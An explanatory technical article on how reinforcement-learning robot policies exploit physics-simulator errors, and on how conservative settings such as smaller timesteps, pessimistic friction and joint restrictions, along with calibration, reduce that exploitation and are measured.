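# Conservative simulator settings against policy exploitation in robot reinforcement learning

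## How policies exploit simulators and what makes a setting conservative

Reinforcement learning trains a controller by trial and error. The controller, or policy, is usually a neural network that takes in a robot's sensor readings and outputs commands for its joints. At every step, a formula computes a reward, which might be higher for moving forward and lower for falling over. The training algorithm adjusts the network to increase the return, which is the sum of these rewards.

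Training takes many attempts, most of the early attempts are bad, and robots break. *The Open Ant* (Lupu, Spieler and colleagues, 2026) describes a four-legged research robot designed to withstand this treatment, but still reports cracked leg housings, a broken leg and holes in the feet. Most engineers therefore train in a simulator, a program that computes how the robot would move, and then copy the finished policy to the robot. Simulation is also fast. *mjlab* (2026) presents a training framework that steps thousands of simulated robots at once on a graphics processor.

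Every simulator gets some of the physics wrong. *Simulator exploitation* occurs when a policy earns reward in simulation through behaviour that works only because of these errors and fails on the real robot. Engineers use a family of settings to counter this, nearly all of which have drawbacks. Following a simulated robot through a fraction of a second helps show what each setting does.

### The simulation loop

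Menlo's humanoid robot Asimov is a convenient example because the company publishes its simulator settings. *Simulation Training Environment*, a chapter of the robot's documentation, describes a policy that controls 12 leg joints in MuJoCo, a physics engine widely used in robotics research. Four of the simulator's settings matter here.

| Setting | Asimov's value | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Physics timestep | 5 ms | simulated time that the engine advances in one update |
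| Decimation | 4 | number of physics timesteps for which one policy action holds |
| Policy rate | 50 Hz | new actions per simulated second |
| Solver iterations | 10 | passes of the method that finds contact and joint forces within a timestep |

First, the policy receives the joint positions and velocities, along with the body's orientation and rotation. Some of the joint readings are up to two steps old because the real robot reads its joints in turn. The policy then outputs 12 numbers, which the software converts into a target position for each of the 12 joints.

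A PD controller, a simple low-level controller, then turns each target into a torque:

torque = stiffness gain × (target position − actual position) − damping gain × joint speed

The stiffness gain pulls the joint toward its target like a spring, and the damping gain resists motion. Menlo scales each of the policy's outputs by 0.30 × effort / stiffness, where effort is the joint's torque limit. The stiffness cancels in the torque formula, so an output of 1 gives a torque command of 30% of that limit when the joint is at rest in its neutral position. Asimov's simulated motors then apply a delay, friction and a torque ceiling that depends on speed.

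The engine also has to find out what is touching what. It computes where every part of the body is and lists the contacts, typically a foot or two on the floor. (MuJoCo does this before it computes the forces of its own built-in motors. The contact check needs only the positions of the bodies, so it can come before or after the torques.)

Next come the forces. MuJoCo's *Computation*, the chapter of the engine's manual that sets out the mathematics, gives the equation of motion as

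M·a + c = τ + Jᵀf

where M is the inertia of the body, a the joint accelerations, c the effect of gravity and of existing motion, τ the applied torques, f the contact forces, and Jᵀ a matrix that converts contact forces into joint torques. That leaves two unknowns, a and f, and f is the hard one, because the contacts depend on each other: more load on one foot means less on the other. So the solver starts from a guess and improves it pass by pass. Each pass is a solver iteration.

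Finally, the integrator adds 5 ms times the acceleration to each velocity and updates the positions accordingly. The *Simulation* chapter of MuJoCo's manual describes the whole process as a loop that sets the controls and calls one function. For Asimov, the loop runs four times with the same 12 targets, and the torques change each time because the joints have moved. The policy acts again after 20 ms and sets new targets. One simulated second contains 50 actions, 200 physics timesteps and up to 2,000 solver iterations.

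Errors enter the simulation in two ways. The first is that the physics engine solves its equations only approximately. It checks for contacts once per timestep, so a foot landing at one metre per second can sink as much as 5 mm into the floor before the engine applies a contact force. If the solver stops too early, the contact forces are also left slightly out of balance.

In the second, the equations themselves are wrong. The friction coefficient may be incorrect, a motor delay may be missing, or the contact law may only approximate how rubber behaves on wood. MuJoCo uses soft contacts, which let bodies overlap a little, and its manual describes soft and hard contact models alike as "different approximations to physical reality". It lists side effects of soft contacts: a contact can keep pushing while the surfaces are already separating, and friction may dissipate less energy than it should.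 The manual calls these effects numerically small and argues that the deviations from hard contact make soft robot feet more realistic. That may well be right for ordinary simulation, but policy training is more demanding, and a small error can matter a good deal there.

### Why training finds the errors

The reward in the Open Ant project is the distance the robot's body has moved in the desired direction since the last step. It does not depend on how the robot moved.

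Suppose a flaw in the contact model lets a robot move forward a tenth of a millimetre per timestep by shaking a foot in a certain way. At 200 timesteps a second, that is 2 cm/s. One of the algorithms that Lupu and colleagues ran on the physical robot reached 2 to 4 cm/s after about an hour of learning, so the flaw alone would move the robot about as fast as slow, real walking. Early in training, the actions are close to random, and a few simulated robots will shake their feet in roughly this way by accident. They score slightly higher, so the algorithm makes those actions more likely. The next batch of robots shakes harder, and the cycle repeats. With 4,000 copies each taking 50 actions a second, training tries 200,000 actions per simulated second, so it will probably find even a flaw that appears only in an unusual posture.

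There is a more general way to put it. For any policy,

simulated return = real return + error

and the error can have either sign. Where the simulator is too harsh, policies score badly and training moves away from them. Where it is too generous, training moves in. So even if the errors averaged out to zero across all possible policies, the policy that training settles on would tend to have a positive one. (Engineers estimate that error as the exploitation gap, the policy's return in its training simulation minus its return on the robot or in a more accurate simulation.) This is also why a simulator can look good when someone replays recorded motions in it and still be a poor place to train.

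*Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026), a paper from Google Research, says that the learning algorithm will "inevitably discover and exploit the tiniest inaccuracies" in the simulator. The paper uses "simulator exploitation" and "reality gap" interchangeably, but it is better to distinguish them. A reality gap is any difference between simulator and robot, including the many that merely make a policy clumsy, while exploitation requires the policy to benefit from the difference.

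Early experiments with the Open Ant are a clear example of policies exploiting a simulator. The robot weighs 1.2 kg, has eight motors and copies the shape of a popular simulated benchmark. Lupu and colleagues trained policies in a MuJoCo model of it, and some learned to jitter the feet very fast, with commands that jumped between extremes (bang-bang control). In simulation the jitter pushed the robot forward and earned high reward, but the physical robot could not reproduce it. The team gives no speeds or returns for these policies, so the extent of the exploitation is unknown.

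They turned the exploit into a test by sending high-frequency commands to the simulated motors and checking whether the robot slid along the ground instead of shaking in place. They then stopped the sliding by changing two groups of MuJoCo parameters, *solref* and *solimp*, which govern how soft and how damped contacts are. They also found that their simulated PD controller reacted too aggressively to small errors, which can produce jerky motion, so they added a time constant of 0.12 seconds to the motor model to make it respond more gradually.

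In their reported transfer experiments, they trained 2,304 policies in simulation and tried ten on the robot, chosen to span simulated speeds from 13 to 23 cm/s. All ten walked in the right direction with some success, so "inevitably" is too strong, at least if it means that every policy learns a useless trick. But the fastest policy in simulation came only sixth on the robot. One would expect such a change in ranking if the error term differs from policy to policy, though tangled cables hampered some of the robots and may explain part of it.

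Other simulated agents have exploited physics in similar ways. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of unexpected solutions from machine learning, describes a well-known case from 2020 in which Baker and colleagues had teams of simulated agents play hide-and-seek in MuJoCo. The agents could apply a force to themselves whether or not they were standing on anything, so the seekers learned to climb onto boxes and ride them to the hiders' shelter. The hiders learned that pushing a ramp into a corner at the right angle sent it through the wall, out of the seekers' reach.

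Dharna and colleagues separate cases like these from reward hacking, in which the agent stays within the intended mechanics but the objective is badly chosen. The distinction matters for robots because better physics will not remove an ugly gait that the reward favors and the real machine can also perform. Somebody has to rewrite the reward. Some cases are hard to classify. After researchers removed the rule that ended an episode when the torso dropped too low, one simulated humanoid in the collection fell over and slid along on its hips. Whether that counts as simulator exploitation depends on whether a real humanoid could slide like that on a real floor, which nobody seems to have checked.

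Policies also exploit the mistakes of simulators that have no physics engine. A *learned simulator* is a neural network trained to predict the robot's next state from its recent states and commands; engineers run it forward on its own predictions and train the policy on the imagined motion. Singh (2026), in *Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots*, trained policies in three rebuilt versions of a published learned simulator for ANYmal D, a four-legged robot. Inside those simulators the policies earned returns of 5.13, 3.95 and 3.79, against 2.07 for a policy from the original release. Singh then ran all of them in a MuJoCo model of the robot, where the three high scorers fell in every episode and the low scorer fell in 10% of them. This was one pilot with a handful of policies and no hardware, but the ordering is clear. The data behind the rebuilt simulators contained no falls, so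 the networks could not learn what falling looks like, and the robots almost never fell in the imagined motion. Uncertainty penalties, which subtract reward where a learned simulator's predictions look unreliable, are meant to keep policies away from states the data don't cover.

### Refinements, pessimistic settings and restrictions

A *conservative setting* is a simulator setting that engineers choose to give a policy fewer opportunities to exploit the simulator, usually with some drawback. The three kinds of conservative setting act on different parts of the loop.

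A *refinement*, such as a smaller physics timestep, solves the simulator's own equations more accurately. *Scaling Whole-Body Human Musculoskeletal Behavior Emulation for Specificity and Diversity* (2026) describes a simulated muscle-driven human body with a 2 ms timestep, compared with 5 ms for Asimov. Both have a policy rate of 50 Hz, so the muscle model computes 10 physics timesteps per policy step (its decimation) instead of 4. The paper's stated reason for the smaller timestep is numerical stability, not preventing exploitation, but the setting is the same.

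A *pessimistic setting* makes the simulated world less favourable than engineers believe the real one is. Lupu and colleagues measured their floor's friction by standing the robot on a tilted plate of the same material, and used the resulting coefficient of 0.6 in simulation. A coefficient of 0.4 would have been pessimistic, because a gait that needs all the grip of the real floor would slip in simulation and lose reward.

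A *restriction* narrows what the policy can command. Examples include torque limits, filters, slower policy rates and narrower joint ranges. Lupu and colleagues limited each knee to a 20° range with a 50° offset, and each hip to a 45° range, for one of their learning algorithms. They did this for learning on the physical robot, where there is no simulator to exploit, but engineers can impose the same limits in simulation.

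These kinds of conservative settings fail in different ways. A refinement, such as a shorter timestep, takes more computation, but if the simulator's equations are right, it doesn't prevent the policy from doing anything the real robot could do. It can't correct errors in the model, though. A friction coefficient that is wrong at a 5 ms timestep is just as wrong at 2 ms. Shrinking the timestep brings the simulation closer to the exact solution of the simulator's equations, but those equations may not describe the real robot accurately.

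Pessimistic settings and restrictions can guard against wrong equations without correcting them, because they leave a margin for error. But that margin can also rule out good behaviour. A policy trained only on slippery floors may take short, flat steps on a floor that would support long ones. Lupu and colleagues say that their robot, the Open Ant, can keep walking after rolling onto its back if its knees have their full range of 70° either way. With the 20° range, it loses that ability, whether or not the wider range would have led to an exploit.

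*Too Much of a Good Thing* (2026), a position paper on humanoid robots, argues that constraints taken from the real world make policies explore poorly during training. If so, a restriction might stop training from reaching a gait that satisfies it, as well as ruling out behaviors that violate it. This diagnosis is plausible, but experiments are needed to show how often the problem occurs.

Whether a setting is pessimistic also depends on the behaviour. Low friction makes walking harder, but it would have helped the humanoid that slid along on its hips. An engineer who lowers friction to discourage one exploit may therefore make another easier.

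Extra computation is easier to notice than a gait the policy never found. The engineer can see right away that training takes longer, but the missed gait doesn't appear in the training logs. The robot still walks, if a bit slowly, so the engineer has no obvious reason to suspect the settings.

Not every change that removes an exploit fits clearly into one of the three kinds. Asimov's simulated motor delay is a correction to the model, because the real motors have a delay. The Open Ant's new contact parameters are harder to classify. They changed the equations, so they were not a refinement. Whether they were a correction or a pessimistic setting depends on how the real feet behave under fast jitter, which the team judged by eliminating the sliding, not by measuring the contact itself. Menlo calls Asimov's range of velocity commands conservative in the everyday sense of the word. The range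 limits how fast an operator may ask the robot to walk, but it does not limit the joint commands the policy can use to reach that speed.

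## Measuring how much exploitation a setting removes

A conservative setting can remove exploitation and still leave the robot with a poor policy, so engineers need to measure both effects. Both measurements use a *reference simulation*, a slower and more accurate simulation in which engineers test a finished policy but do not train it. Let J_train be a policy's average return in the simulator that trained it, and J_ref its average return in the reference. Then

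exploitation gap = J_train(policy) − J_ref(policy)

cost of caution = J_ref(best available policy) − J_ref(conservatively trained policy)

Here is an example with invented numbers.

| Policy | Return in training | Return in reference | Exploitation gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained with default settings | 100 | 60 | 40 |
| Trained with conservative settings | 80 | 78 | 2 |
| Best available | not needed | 90 | not needed |

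The conservative settings cut the gap from 40 to 2, but caution loses 90 − 78 = 12 points. The conservative policy is 18 points better in the reference, although someone looking only at the training logs would think it was 20 points worse.

The gap can't be used alone, because a policy that does nothing has almost no gap. One policy in Singh's audit of a learned simulator stood still and never fell, but its speed error was 0.80 m/s. Measuring the shortfall from the best available policy would reveal a failure like that. However, "best available" means the best that anyone has found, so the true shortfall may be larger than 12. Some of the 12 may also come from an unlucky training run rather than from caution.

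Pessimistic settings make the gap harder to interpret. Suppose a slippery training floor takes 15 points off a gait's return and a contact flaw adds 10. The gap on a normal floor is then −5, which looks like no exploitation. To find the flaw, the engineer has to test the policy in a second reference that keeps the slippery floor and differs from training only in solving contacts more accurately.

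Related measures are older. Muratore, Gienger and Peters (2019), in *Assessing Transferability from Simulation to Reality for Reinforcement Learning*, considered an engineer who doesn't know a robot's exact masses and friction. The engineer samples n plausible sets of values and trains a policy to maximise Ĵₙ, its average return over those n simulators. J is the return averaged over all plausible values. For any fixed policy, Ĵₙ equals J on average. But training chooses the policy after seeing the sample, so

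E[max Ĵₙ] ≥ max E[Ĵₙ] = max J

The difference between the two ends, called the simulation optimisation bias, is therefore never negative. This proves, for one kind of error, that training tends to settle on policies whose performance the simulator overestimates.

Muratore and colleagues' second quantity, the optimality gap, is the performance lost to caution, measured against the true best policy. Nobody knows that policy, so they estimate the gap from the sampled simulators, and on average their estimate is too high. Measuring the loss against the best policy found so far gives an estimate that is too low. Their proof assumes that the real robot is one of the plausible simulators, so the guarantee doesn't apply if the robot has a motor delay that every simulator lacks.

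*PolySim* (Lei, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) defines a sim-to-real gap as the largest absolute difference between simulated and real return over a class of policies. That suits a worst-case theorem, but it counts underestimates of real return as well as overestimates, and it includes policies that training would never find. The signed gap for the policy that training produced is more useful for judging a setting.

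### The train-and-test grid

Researchers can determine how well a setting works by training policies under each setting, with several random seeds, and testing every policy under every setting. The results form a grid with a row for each training setting and a column for each test setting. The diagonal contains J_train, and the column for the most accurate setting contains J_ref.

*UniLab* (2026) presents a framework for training robots on two physics engines and includes a small grid of this kind. For each of four tasks on a simulated G1 humanoid, the team trained one policy in each engine, then ran each policy for 100 episodes in both engines.

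| Task | Trained in | Return in own engine | Return in other engine | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walking | MotrixSim | 408.38 | 405.46 | 2.92 |
| Walking | MuJoCoUni | 354.41 | 354.00 | 0.41 |
| Dance | MotrixSim | 45.26 | 45.17 | 0.09 |
| Dance | MuJoCoUni | 45.36 | 45.34 | 0.02 |
| Shuttle run | MotrixSim | 45.80 | 42.28 | 3.52 |
| Shuttle run | MuJoCoUni | 32.64 | 31.95 | 0.69 |
| Wall flip | MotrixSim | 84.46 | 79.46 | 5.00 |
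| Wall flip | MuJoCoUni | 80.61 | 77.44 | 3.17 |

All eight policies do worse in the engine they weren't trained in. A difference in accuracy between the engines can't explain this, because the drop occurs whichever engine the policy was trained in. More likely, each policy has adapted to details of its own engine, including harmless ones. An exploitation gap therefore mixes exploitation with ordinary specialisation, and a small positive gap is weak evidence of an exploit. The shuttle run looks more worrying, since the share of episodes completed fell from 100% to 92% for one policy and from 97% to 91% for the other. But there is only one policy per engine and task, so another seed might give different results.

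Replaying a single episode can separate an exploit from specialisation. *When the Simulator Fails, Not the Policy* (2026) describes a tool that records a simulated episode, replays the same commands exactly, and then reruns them with one solver parameter changed. In one episode, a can that the robot had placed in a basket went from 0.2 to 22 m/s within a single physics timestep, with no part of the robot touching it. The solver had detected an overlap between the can and the basket wall and removed it all at once. When the solver removed the overlap over several timesteps instead, the episode counted as a success. This error hurt the policy rather than helping it, but the same test should work on exploits. If a robot stops sliding forward when only the solver changes, the solver was producing the slide. But recorded commands can't react to a stumble, so the test is probably better suited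 to short episodes than to long walks.

The reward must also stay fixed. UniLab used different reward weights for training in its two engines, so it warns against comparing returns between policies from different engines. The exploitation gap can still be measured on UniLab's grid because it compares a policy with itself under one reward, but the cost of caution can't, because it compares two policies.

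Restrictions such as torque limits and action filters are deployed on the robot with the policy, so they should stay on in every test, unlike settings such as the timestep or friction coefficient, which are used only in the simulator. Testing a policy without its filter can show whether the policy has come to depend on the filter, but it doesn't predict how the robot will behave.

The experiment should change one setting at a time and then test pairs. Suppose that in the invented example, a smaller timestep alone cuts the gap by 30 and more solver iterations alone cut it by 25. If both remove the same contact error, using them together will cut the gap by less than 55, and an engineer who adds the two figures will overestimate the benefit and spend compute on two fixes for the same error.

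The experiment needs a manageable amount of compute. It could test six settings: timestep, solver iterations, contact parameters, policy rate, joint and torque limits, and action filters. With two values for each, there is one default condition, six single changes and 15 pairs. Running these 22 conditions with five seeds each takes 110 training runs. Flores Alvarez, Lintu and Hong (2026), in *Around the World*, trained a walking policy for a 270 g four-legged robot in about eight hours on one consumer graphics card. At that rate, the 110 runs would take about 880 hours, or 37 days on one card. Refinements would add to this.

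### Confounds

Changing one simulator setting can also change how often the policy acts. Menlo's humanoid Asimov has a 5 ms timestep and a decimation of 4, so its policy acts every 20 ms. If an experiment halves the timestep and leaves the decimation at 4, the policy acts every 10 ms instead. Raising the decimation to 8 keeps the policy rate at 50 Hz.

The policy rate in turn affects the time horizon set by the discount factor, which makes rewards count for less the further in the future they are. With a discount of 0.99 per action, a reward 100 actions away counts for about 37% of its value. Those 100 actions take two seconds at 50 Hz but four seconds at 25 Hz. Keeping the same horizon at 25 Hz requires a discount of about 0.98, which is a reasonable adjustment if the paper reports it. Retuning the discount or the reward weights until the conservative run looks good is misleading, because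 either change can produce an improvement that readers will credit to the setting.

Returns can also change just because the policy acts more often. A policy that collects a reward at every action collects twice as much per second at 100 Hz as at 50 Hz, even if the robot moves identically. UniLab avoids this for a walking four-legged robot by multiplying each reward by the duration of the policy step.

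The comparison also depends on whether runs get the same number of environment steps or the same computing time. Suppose the physics engine accounts for half of an eight-hour training run. Halving the timestep would double the physics time and stretch the run to 12 hours. The refined run would then need 50% more computing time to finish the same number of steps, or finish only two thirds of them in eight hours. Both comparisons are valid, but a setting could do better under one and worse under the other, so it's best to report both.

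Simulator defaults can also mislead. *SKooP* (2026), a paper on training legged robots, notes that the simulator Isaac Gym sets rotor inertia (the resistance of a motor's spinning part to changes in speed) to zero by default. The policy failed in MuJoCo with that value. The reported MuJoCo tests used 0.005 kg m² unless stated otherwise, and none ended in failure. Copying the zero into the reference would produce a large exploitation gap, much of it due to one default.

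### Errors that the reference shares

A reference simulation can reveal only errors that it doesn't share with the training simulation. Flores Alvarez and colleagues trained their policy in Isaac Gym with a 2 ms timestep. Before putting it on the robot, they tested it in MuJoCo at 1 ms and in Isaac Lab, a newer simulator, at 2 ms. This is a good check on the engines' contact and integration methods. But all three simulations used motor parameters that the team had fitted from tests on a single leg. If the fit had been badly wrong, the three simulations could have given similar results that didn't match the robot's behavior. Checking for this required tests on the robot, which followed speed commands with a root-mean-square error of 0.037 m/s upright and 0.050 m/s upside down.

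The measure of success can share an error as well. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (Abuelsamen, 2026), a review of 113 learning-based methods for robot hands, gives an example from an earlier grasping paper. When a simulated hand sinks deep into an object, the object can get tangled in the hand and fail to drop, so the grasp counts as a success. A reference that lets the hand sink in may also count the grasp as a success. Abuelsamen proposes measuring something the policy was never trained to optimise, in this case how deep the hand sinks.

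Engineers have to test on the real robot to find out whether a reference predicts its performance. *Sim2Real Predictivity* (2019) ran the same indoor navigation policies in the Habitat simulator and on a physical robot. The correlation between success in simulation and success in reality was 0.18, largely because the policies had learned to slide along walls. A second simulator that also allowed sliding would have reproduced the inflated scores. The researchers then tuned the simulator's settings to raise the correlation, and reported settings that predicted real performance well.

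*A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026) notes that ordinary (Pearson) correlation becomes unstable when the policies have similar success rates on the robot, and that it doesn't directly test whether the simulator ranks them correctly. Rank correlation tests this directly. Another measure gives more weight to a ranking mistake when the two policies differ widely in reality. An engineer choosing between two settings mostly needs the ranking to be right, but to measure how much return a conservative setting loses, the size of the difference in return must be accurate too.

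### Calibration as an alternative

Engineers can also try to reduce the simulator's error instead of leaving a margin for it. Miller, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *High-Performance Reinforcement Learning on Spot*, did this for Spot, Boston Dynamics' four-legged robot. They trained a policy, ran it on the robot, adjusted the simulator until its data resembled the real data, and then trained again.

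Comparing the two motions moment by moment doesn't work well, because small differences accumulate and the simulated robot drifts away from the real one. So the team compared distributions, meaning how often each combination of joint positions, joint speeds and policy actions occurred, regardless of when. They measured the mismatch in two ways. Wasserstein distance is the least total movement needed to turn one distribution into the other, as if both were piles of earth. Maximum mean discrepancy maps the data into a space with more dimensions and compares the averages there.

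The real robot ran four command sequences five times each, and simulated robots ran the same sequences. A search algorithm then adjusted eight parameters over 100 rounds of 10 candidates each. Two parameters described joint friction, and six described how the knee motor's available torque depends on speed. The torque limits started at ±70 N·m and ended at 97 and −109 N·m. If those estimates are right, an engineer who had kept 70 N·m as a safe guess would have prevented the policy from using torque that the robot can produce.

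After one round of calibration and retraining, Spot's top speed rose from 3.7 or 3.8 m/s (the paper gives both figures) to 5.2 m/s. The robot's standard controller reaches 1.6 m/s. This is strong evidence that a better model can make a robot more agile, which conservative settings often fail to do. The speed gain doesn't show how much exploitation the calibration removed, because the team didn't report returns both in simulation and on the robot. They also made small changes to the reward weights before retraining, so the calibration may not account for all of the gain.

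The calibration data came from the first policy, so the simulator fits best in the states that policy visited, and a new policy may visit others. The team also left Spot's power distribution limits out of the simulator, and both the old and new policies had trouble swinging the legs back quickly enough on the real robot.

Even with calibration, the team kept some safeguards, varying ground friction and body mass during training and giving the simulated robot random pushes. This seems sensible because a motor's torque limit is fairly stable, while ground friction can change from one floor to the next.

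### What papers leave out

Many papers don't give the settings that readers would need to assemble parts of the train-and-test grid from published results. Of the 47 papers in Abuelsamen's review that name a simulator running on graphics processors, 19 don't state how many environments ran in parallel. The paper introducing Isaac Lab gives no physics timestep, decimation or solver iteration count for any task. The papers and documentation for 15 simulators and engines give no default timestep, and they give an iteration count for only four engines.

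Naming the simulator doesn't fill these gaps. Isaac Gym's published settings for one robot hand use a physics timestep of 1/120 second, but the policy step is 1/60 second in one version of the task and 1/20 second in another, so the decimation is either 2 or 6. Isaac Lab can now run on more than one physics engine. Released code helps, but it isn't always reliable. Abuelsamen found that the code disagreed with the text in eight of the 63 papers with readable code. One paper reports 32,000 parallel environments, but its released configuration has 8,000.

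Readers often can't tell whether a method or a simulator setting produced an improvement. One paper in the review reports 54% success for a set of two-handed grasps in Isaac Gym. Another team tested the same grasps in MuJoCo with lower friction, and the success rate halved. Because both the engine and the friction changed, we can't tell from these two numbers which caused the drop.

Hardware tests rarely make up for this because they use few trials, most commonly 10 per reported success rate. Abuelsamen calculates that even 20 trials per method are too few to statistically distinguish two methods whose success rates differ by 20 points. Reliably detecting a difference that size would take about 57 matched pairs of trials. If a conservative setting raised real success from 60% to 75%, hardware tests could easily miss the improvement.

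The review's counts are uncertain because Abuelsamen took notes with the help of a language model, and a value missing from the notes may still be in the paper. A recheck of 34 papers that seemed not to state their number of hardware trials found the number in 15 of them. The review describes no such recheck for environment counts, so fewer than 19 papers may omit them.

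## Smaller physics timesteps

Shortening the physics timestep is the simplest refinement. MuJoCo's developers call the timestep "perhaps the single most important parameter that the user can adjust". A shorter timestep should remove exploits that depend on coarse integration or on contacts being detected late. Nobody seems to have measured how much exploitation it removes.

### What the engine assumes within a timestep

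The engine computes the acceleration once, at the start of a timestep, and treats it as constant for the whole timestep, whose length is h:

new velocity = old velocity + h × acceleration

new position = old position + h × new velocity

This method, semi-implicit Euler, is standard in physics simulation. Real forces change continuously. For example, the pull on a joint weakens as the joint nears its target, but the engine doesn't recalculate the pull until the next timestep. The difference between the computed motion and the exact solution of the same equations is the *integration error*.

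Even a simple fall has some simulation error. The engine moves a body as if it had travelled at its final speed for the whole timestep, so a robot that spends 0.3 seconds in the air ends up 7.4 mm too low with a 5 ms timestep and 1.5 mm too low with a 1 ms timestep. The error shrinks in proportion to the timestep, as errors generally do with this method.

Landing early doesn't help a jumping policy, but other integration errors could. MuJoCo's developers warn that a fast-spinning, irregularly shaped body can gain energy if the engine computes gyroscopic forces (which make a spinning body wobble) only from the speed at the start of each timestep. A policy could turn that energy into reward. The integrator the developers recommend corrects this error for loose objects but not for jointed robots, which need a slower integrator called *implicit*.

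Changing the integrator can sometimes improve stability and accuracy more than shrinking the timestep. The Runge-Kutta method computes the forces four times per timestep and combines the results. MuJoCo's developers found that, on systems that conserve energy, it was more stable and accurate than simpler methods with a timestep four times smaller, which need the same amount of computation. It loses this advantage where damping is strong.

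Some errors remain however small the timestep is. *CENIC* (Kurtz and Castro, 2025) describes gliding, in which a sliding object hovers slightly above the surface, and higher the faster it slides. In MuJoCo, gliding also increases with contact damping and doesn't vanish as the timestep shrinks. A policy that exploits gliding would therefore keep its advantage at any timestep.

*Sim-to-Real Transfer in Deep Reinforcement Learning for Bipedal Locomotion* (2025) notes that solver approximations can also amplify existing modelling errors, so the benefit of a smaller timestep may depend on how accurate the model is.

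### When a stiff joint becomes unstable

Too long a timestep can make a simulated joint vibrate with growing force, even if the real joint is perfectly calm. To see when this happens, take one joint with inertia I and a PD controller with stiffness gain kp and damping gain kd. Let q be the joint's distance from its target and v its speed. In one timestep,

v′ = v − h(kp·q + kd·v)/I

q′ = q + h·v′

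It helps to write A = kp·h²/I and B = kd·h/I, and to measure speed as distance per timestep, w = h·v. Then

w′ = (1 − B)w − A·q

q′ = (1 − B)w + (1 − A)q

Every timestep applies the same two equations, so the motion is a mix of two patterns, each of which gets multiplied by a fixed factor λ per timestep. The two factors are the solutions of

λ² − (2 − A − B)λ + (1 − B) = 0

The joint settles only if both factors lie between −1 and 1 (or, if they are complex numbers, have a size below 1). With positive gains, the joint can become unstable in only one way, when a factor passes −1 and the error flips sign at every timestep without shrinking. Putting λ = −1 into the equation gives 4 − A − 2B = 0, so the joint is stable if

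(kp/I)h² + 2(kd/I)h < 4

*Learning Low-Frequency Motion Control for Robust and Dynamic Robot Locomotion* (Gangapurwala, Campanaro and Havoutis, 2022) used kp = 80 and kd = 2 on ANYmal C, a four-legged robot. The table combines those gains with an invented inertia of 0.005 kg m² for a light joint.

| Timestep | Stiffness term | Damping term | Sum | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 ms | 0.4 | 4.0 | 4.4 | unstable |
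| 2.5 ms | 0.1 | 2.0 | 2.1 | stable |
| 1 ms | 0.016 | 0.8 | 0.816 | stable |

The largest stable timestep is about 4.6 ms. At 5 ms, the error flips sign and grows by 22% every timestep, so it becomes about 50 times larger in a tenth of a second.

Most of the sum comes from damping, even though damping calms a real joint. The engine computes the damping torque from the speed at the start of the timestep and applies it for the full 5 ms. This removes twice the original speed, so the joint ends up moving backwards just as fast. The stiffness torque then makes the vibration grow. Without damping, the same joint would stay stable at timesteps up to 15.8 ms.

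Heavier joints allow much larger timesteps. With an inertia of 0.1 kg m², the sum at 5 ms is 0.22. This is one reason rotor inertia matters. Adding 0.005 kg m² of rotor inertia, the value in SKooP's MuJoCo tests, would reduce the light joint's sum from 4.4 to 2.2.

Simulated motors usually have a torque limit, which would stop an unstable joint's oscillation from growing and probably leave the joint vibrating at 100 Hz. An engineer would be more likely to miss this vibration than a joint that blew up, and a policy could conceivably learn to use the vibration to shuffle the robot along.

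A stable joint can still be inaccurate. With a 2.5 ms timestep, the fastest-decaying part of the light joint's motion disappears in one step, while in the exact solution 41% of it would remain.

The same limit applies in other engines. The *Numerical Methods Primer* in the documentation for DART, an open-source engine, lists stiff springs, damping and high-gain controllers as causes of instability at large timesteps. The documentation for Newton, another engine, includes a similar warning about its semi-implicit solver.

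### Implicit integration and artificial damping

The engine can avoid most of this by computing the damping torque from the speed at the end of the timestep. It doesn't know that speed yet, but it can solve for it:

v′ = v − h(kp·q + kd·v)/(I + h·kd)

Engineers call this implicit damping, as opposed to the explicit damping in the derivation above. The stability condition becomes

(kp/I)h² < 4 + 2(kd/I)h

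Damping now helps, and the timestep limit for the light joint rises from 4.6 ms to about 55 ms. The drawback is that the denominator, I + h·kd, is 0.015 kg m² at 5 ms, so the joint responds to torque as if its inertia were three times its actual value. At 1 ms the factor is 1.4.

In September 2026, MuJoCo gained an integrator called *discrete* that treats stiffness implicitly as well. This keeps position controllers stable at any timestep but adds damping that isn't in the model. For example, a joint with kp = 80, no damping gain and an inertia of 0.005 kg m² should oscillate forever. Instead, its amplitude shrinks every 5 ms by 15% with a 5 ms timestep and by 4% with a 1 ms timestep. The developers describe the integrator as new and subject to change.

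A policy can exploit artificial damping because it can hide vibration. If simulated joints settle too easily, the policy may learn abrupt commands that make the real joints oscillate. In *Simulation Tools for Model-Based Robotics* (2015), Erez, Tassa and Todorov complained that gaming engines gained stability by adding artificial damping, and that two of the engines ignored some of the forces on rotating bodies. A more stable simulation may therefore be less accurate.

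Engineers should also check which damping their engine treats implicitly. MuJoCo's older *Euler* integrator treats joint damping implicitly, but not a motor's damping gain. The recommended *implicitfast* integrator covers both. If the training code computes PD torques outside the engine and passes in only the result, the engine lacks the formula it needs to treat their damping implicitly, so the stricter condition still applies.

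### Contacts missed between timesteps

Because the engine checks for contacts only once per timestep, a foot landing at 2 m/s can sink up to 10 mm into the floor with a 5 ms timestep, but only 2 mm with a 1 ms timestep.

The floor's push on the foot can also cause problems. If the foot sinks deep into the floor, the push may be violent, like the one that threw the can in *When the Simulator Fails, Not the Policy*. A policy might learn to stamp its feet to get such a push. Smaller timesteps keep the foot from sinking as deep, so the policy gains less from stamping.

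Thin objects can pass completely through each other, which engineers call tunnelling. Suppose the edge of a spoon, 3 mm thick, crosses a 3 mm wire at 2 m/s. The two overlap for 6 mm of travel, or 3 ms. With a 5 ms timestep, the engine may check just before and just after the crossing and miss the contact. With a 1 ms timestep, at least one check always falls within the overlap, so the engine detects the contact.

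A rounded foot 40 mm across would overlap a 3 mm board for more than 20 ms, so tunnelling is mostly a problem for robot hands and small objects. Kurtz and Castro demonstrate tunnelling with a robot that drops a spatula, a spoon and a mug into a thin-walled bin, then tips them onto a wire dish rack. They report that simulators with fixed timesteps are prone to objects passing through each other, rattling and unstable contact forces.

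Continuous collision detection is an alternative to shortening every timestep. The engine checks whether bodies touch anywhere between their positions at the start and end of the timestep. For example, a foot that starts 4 mm above the floor and descends at 2 m/s touches down 2 ms into a 5 ms timestep. The engine can stop the foot at the surface, which takes little computation but discards the rest of its motion in that timestep, or it can split the timestep at the moment of contact and compute the remaining 3 ms with the contact force included.

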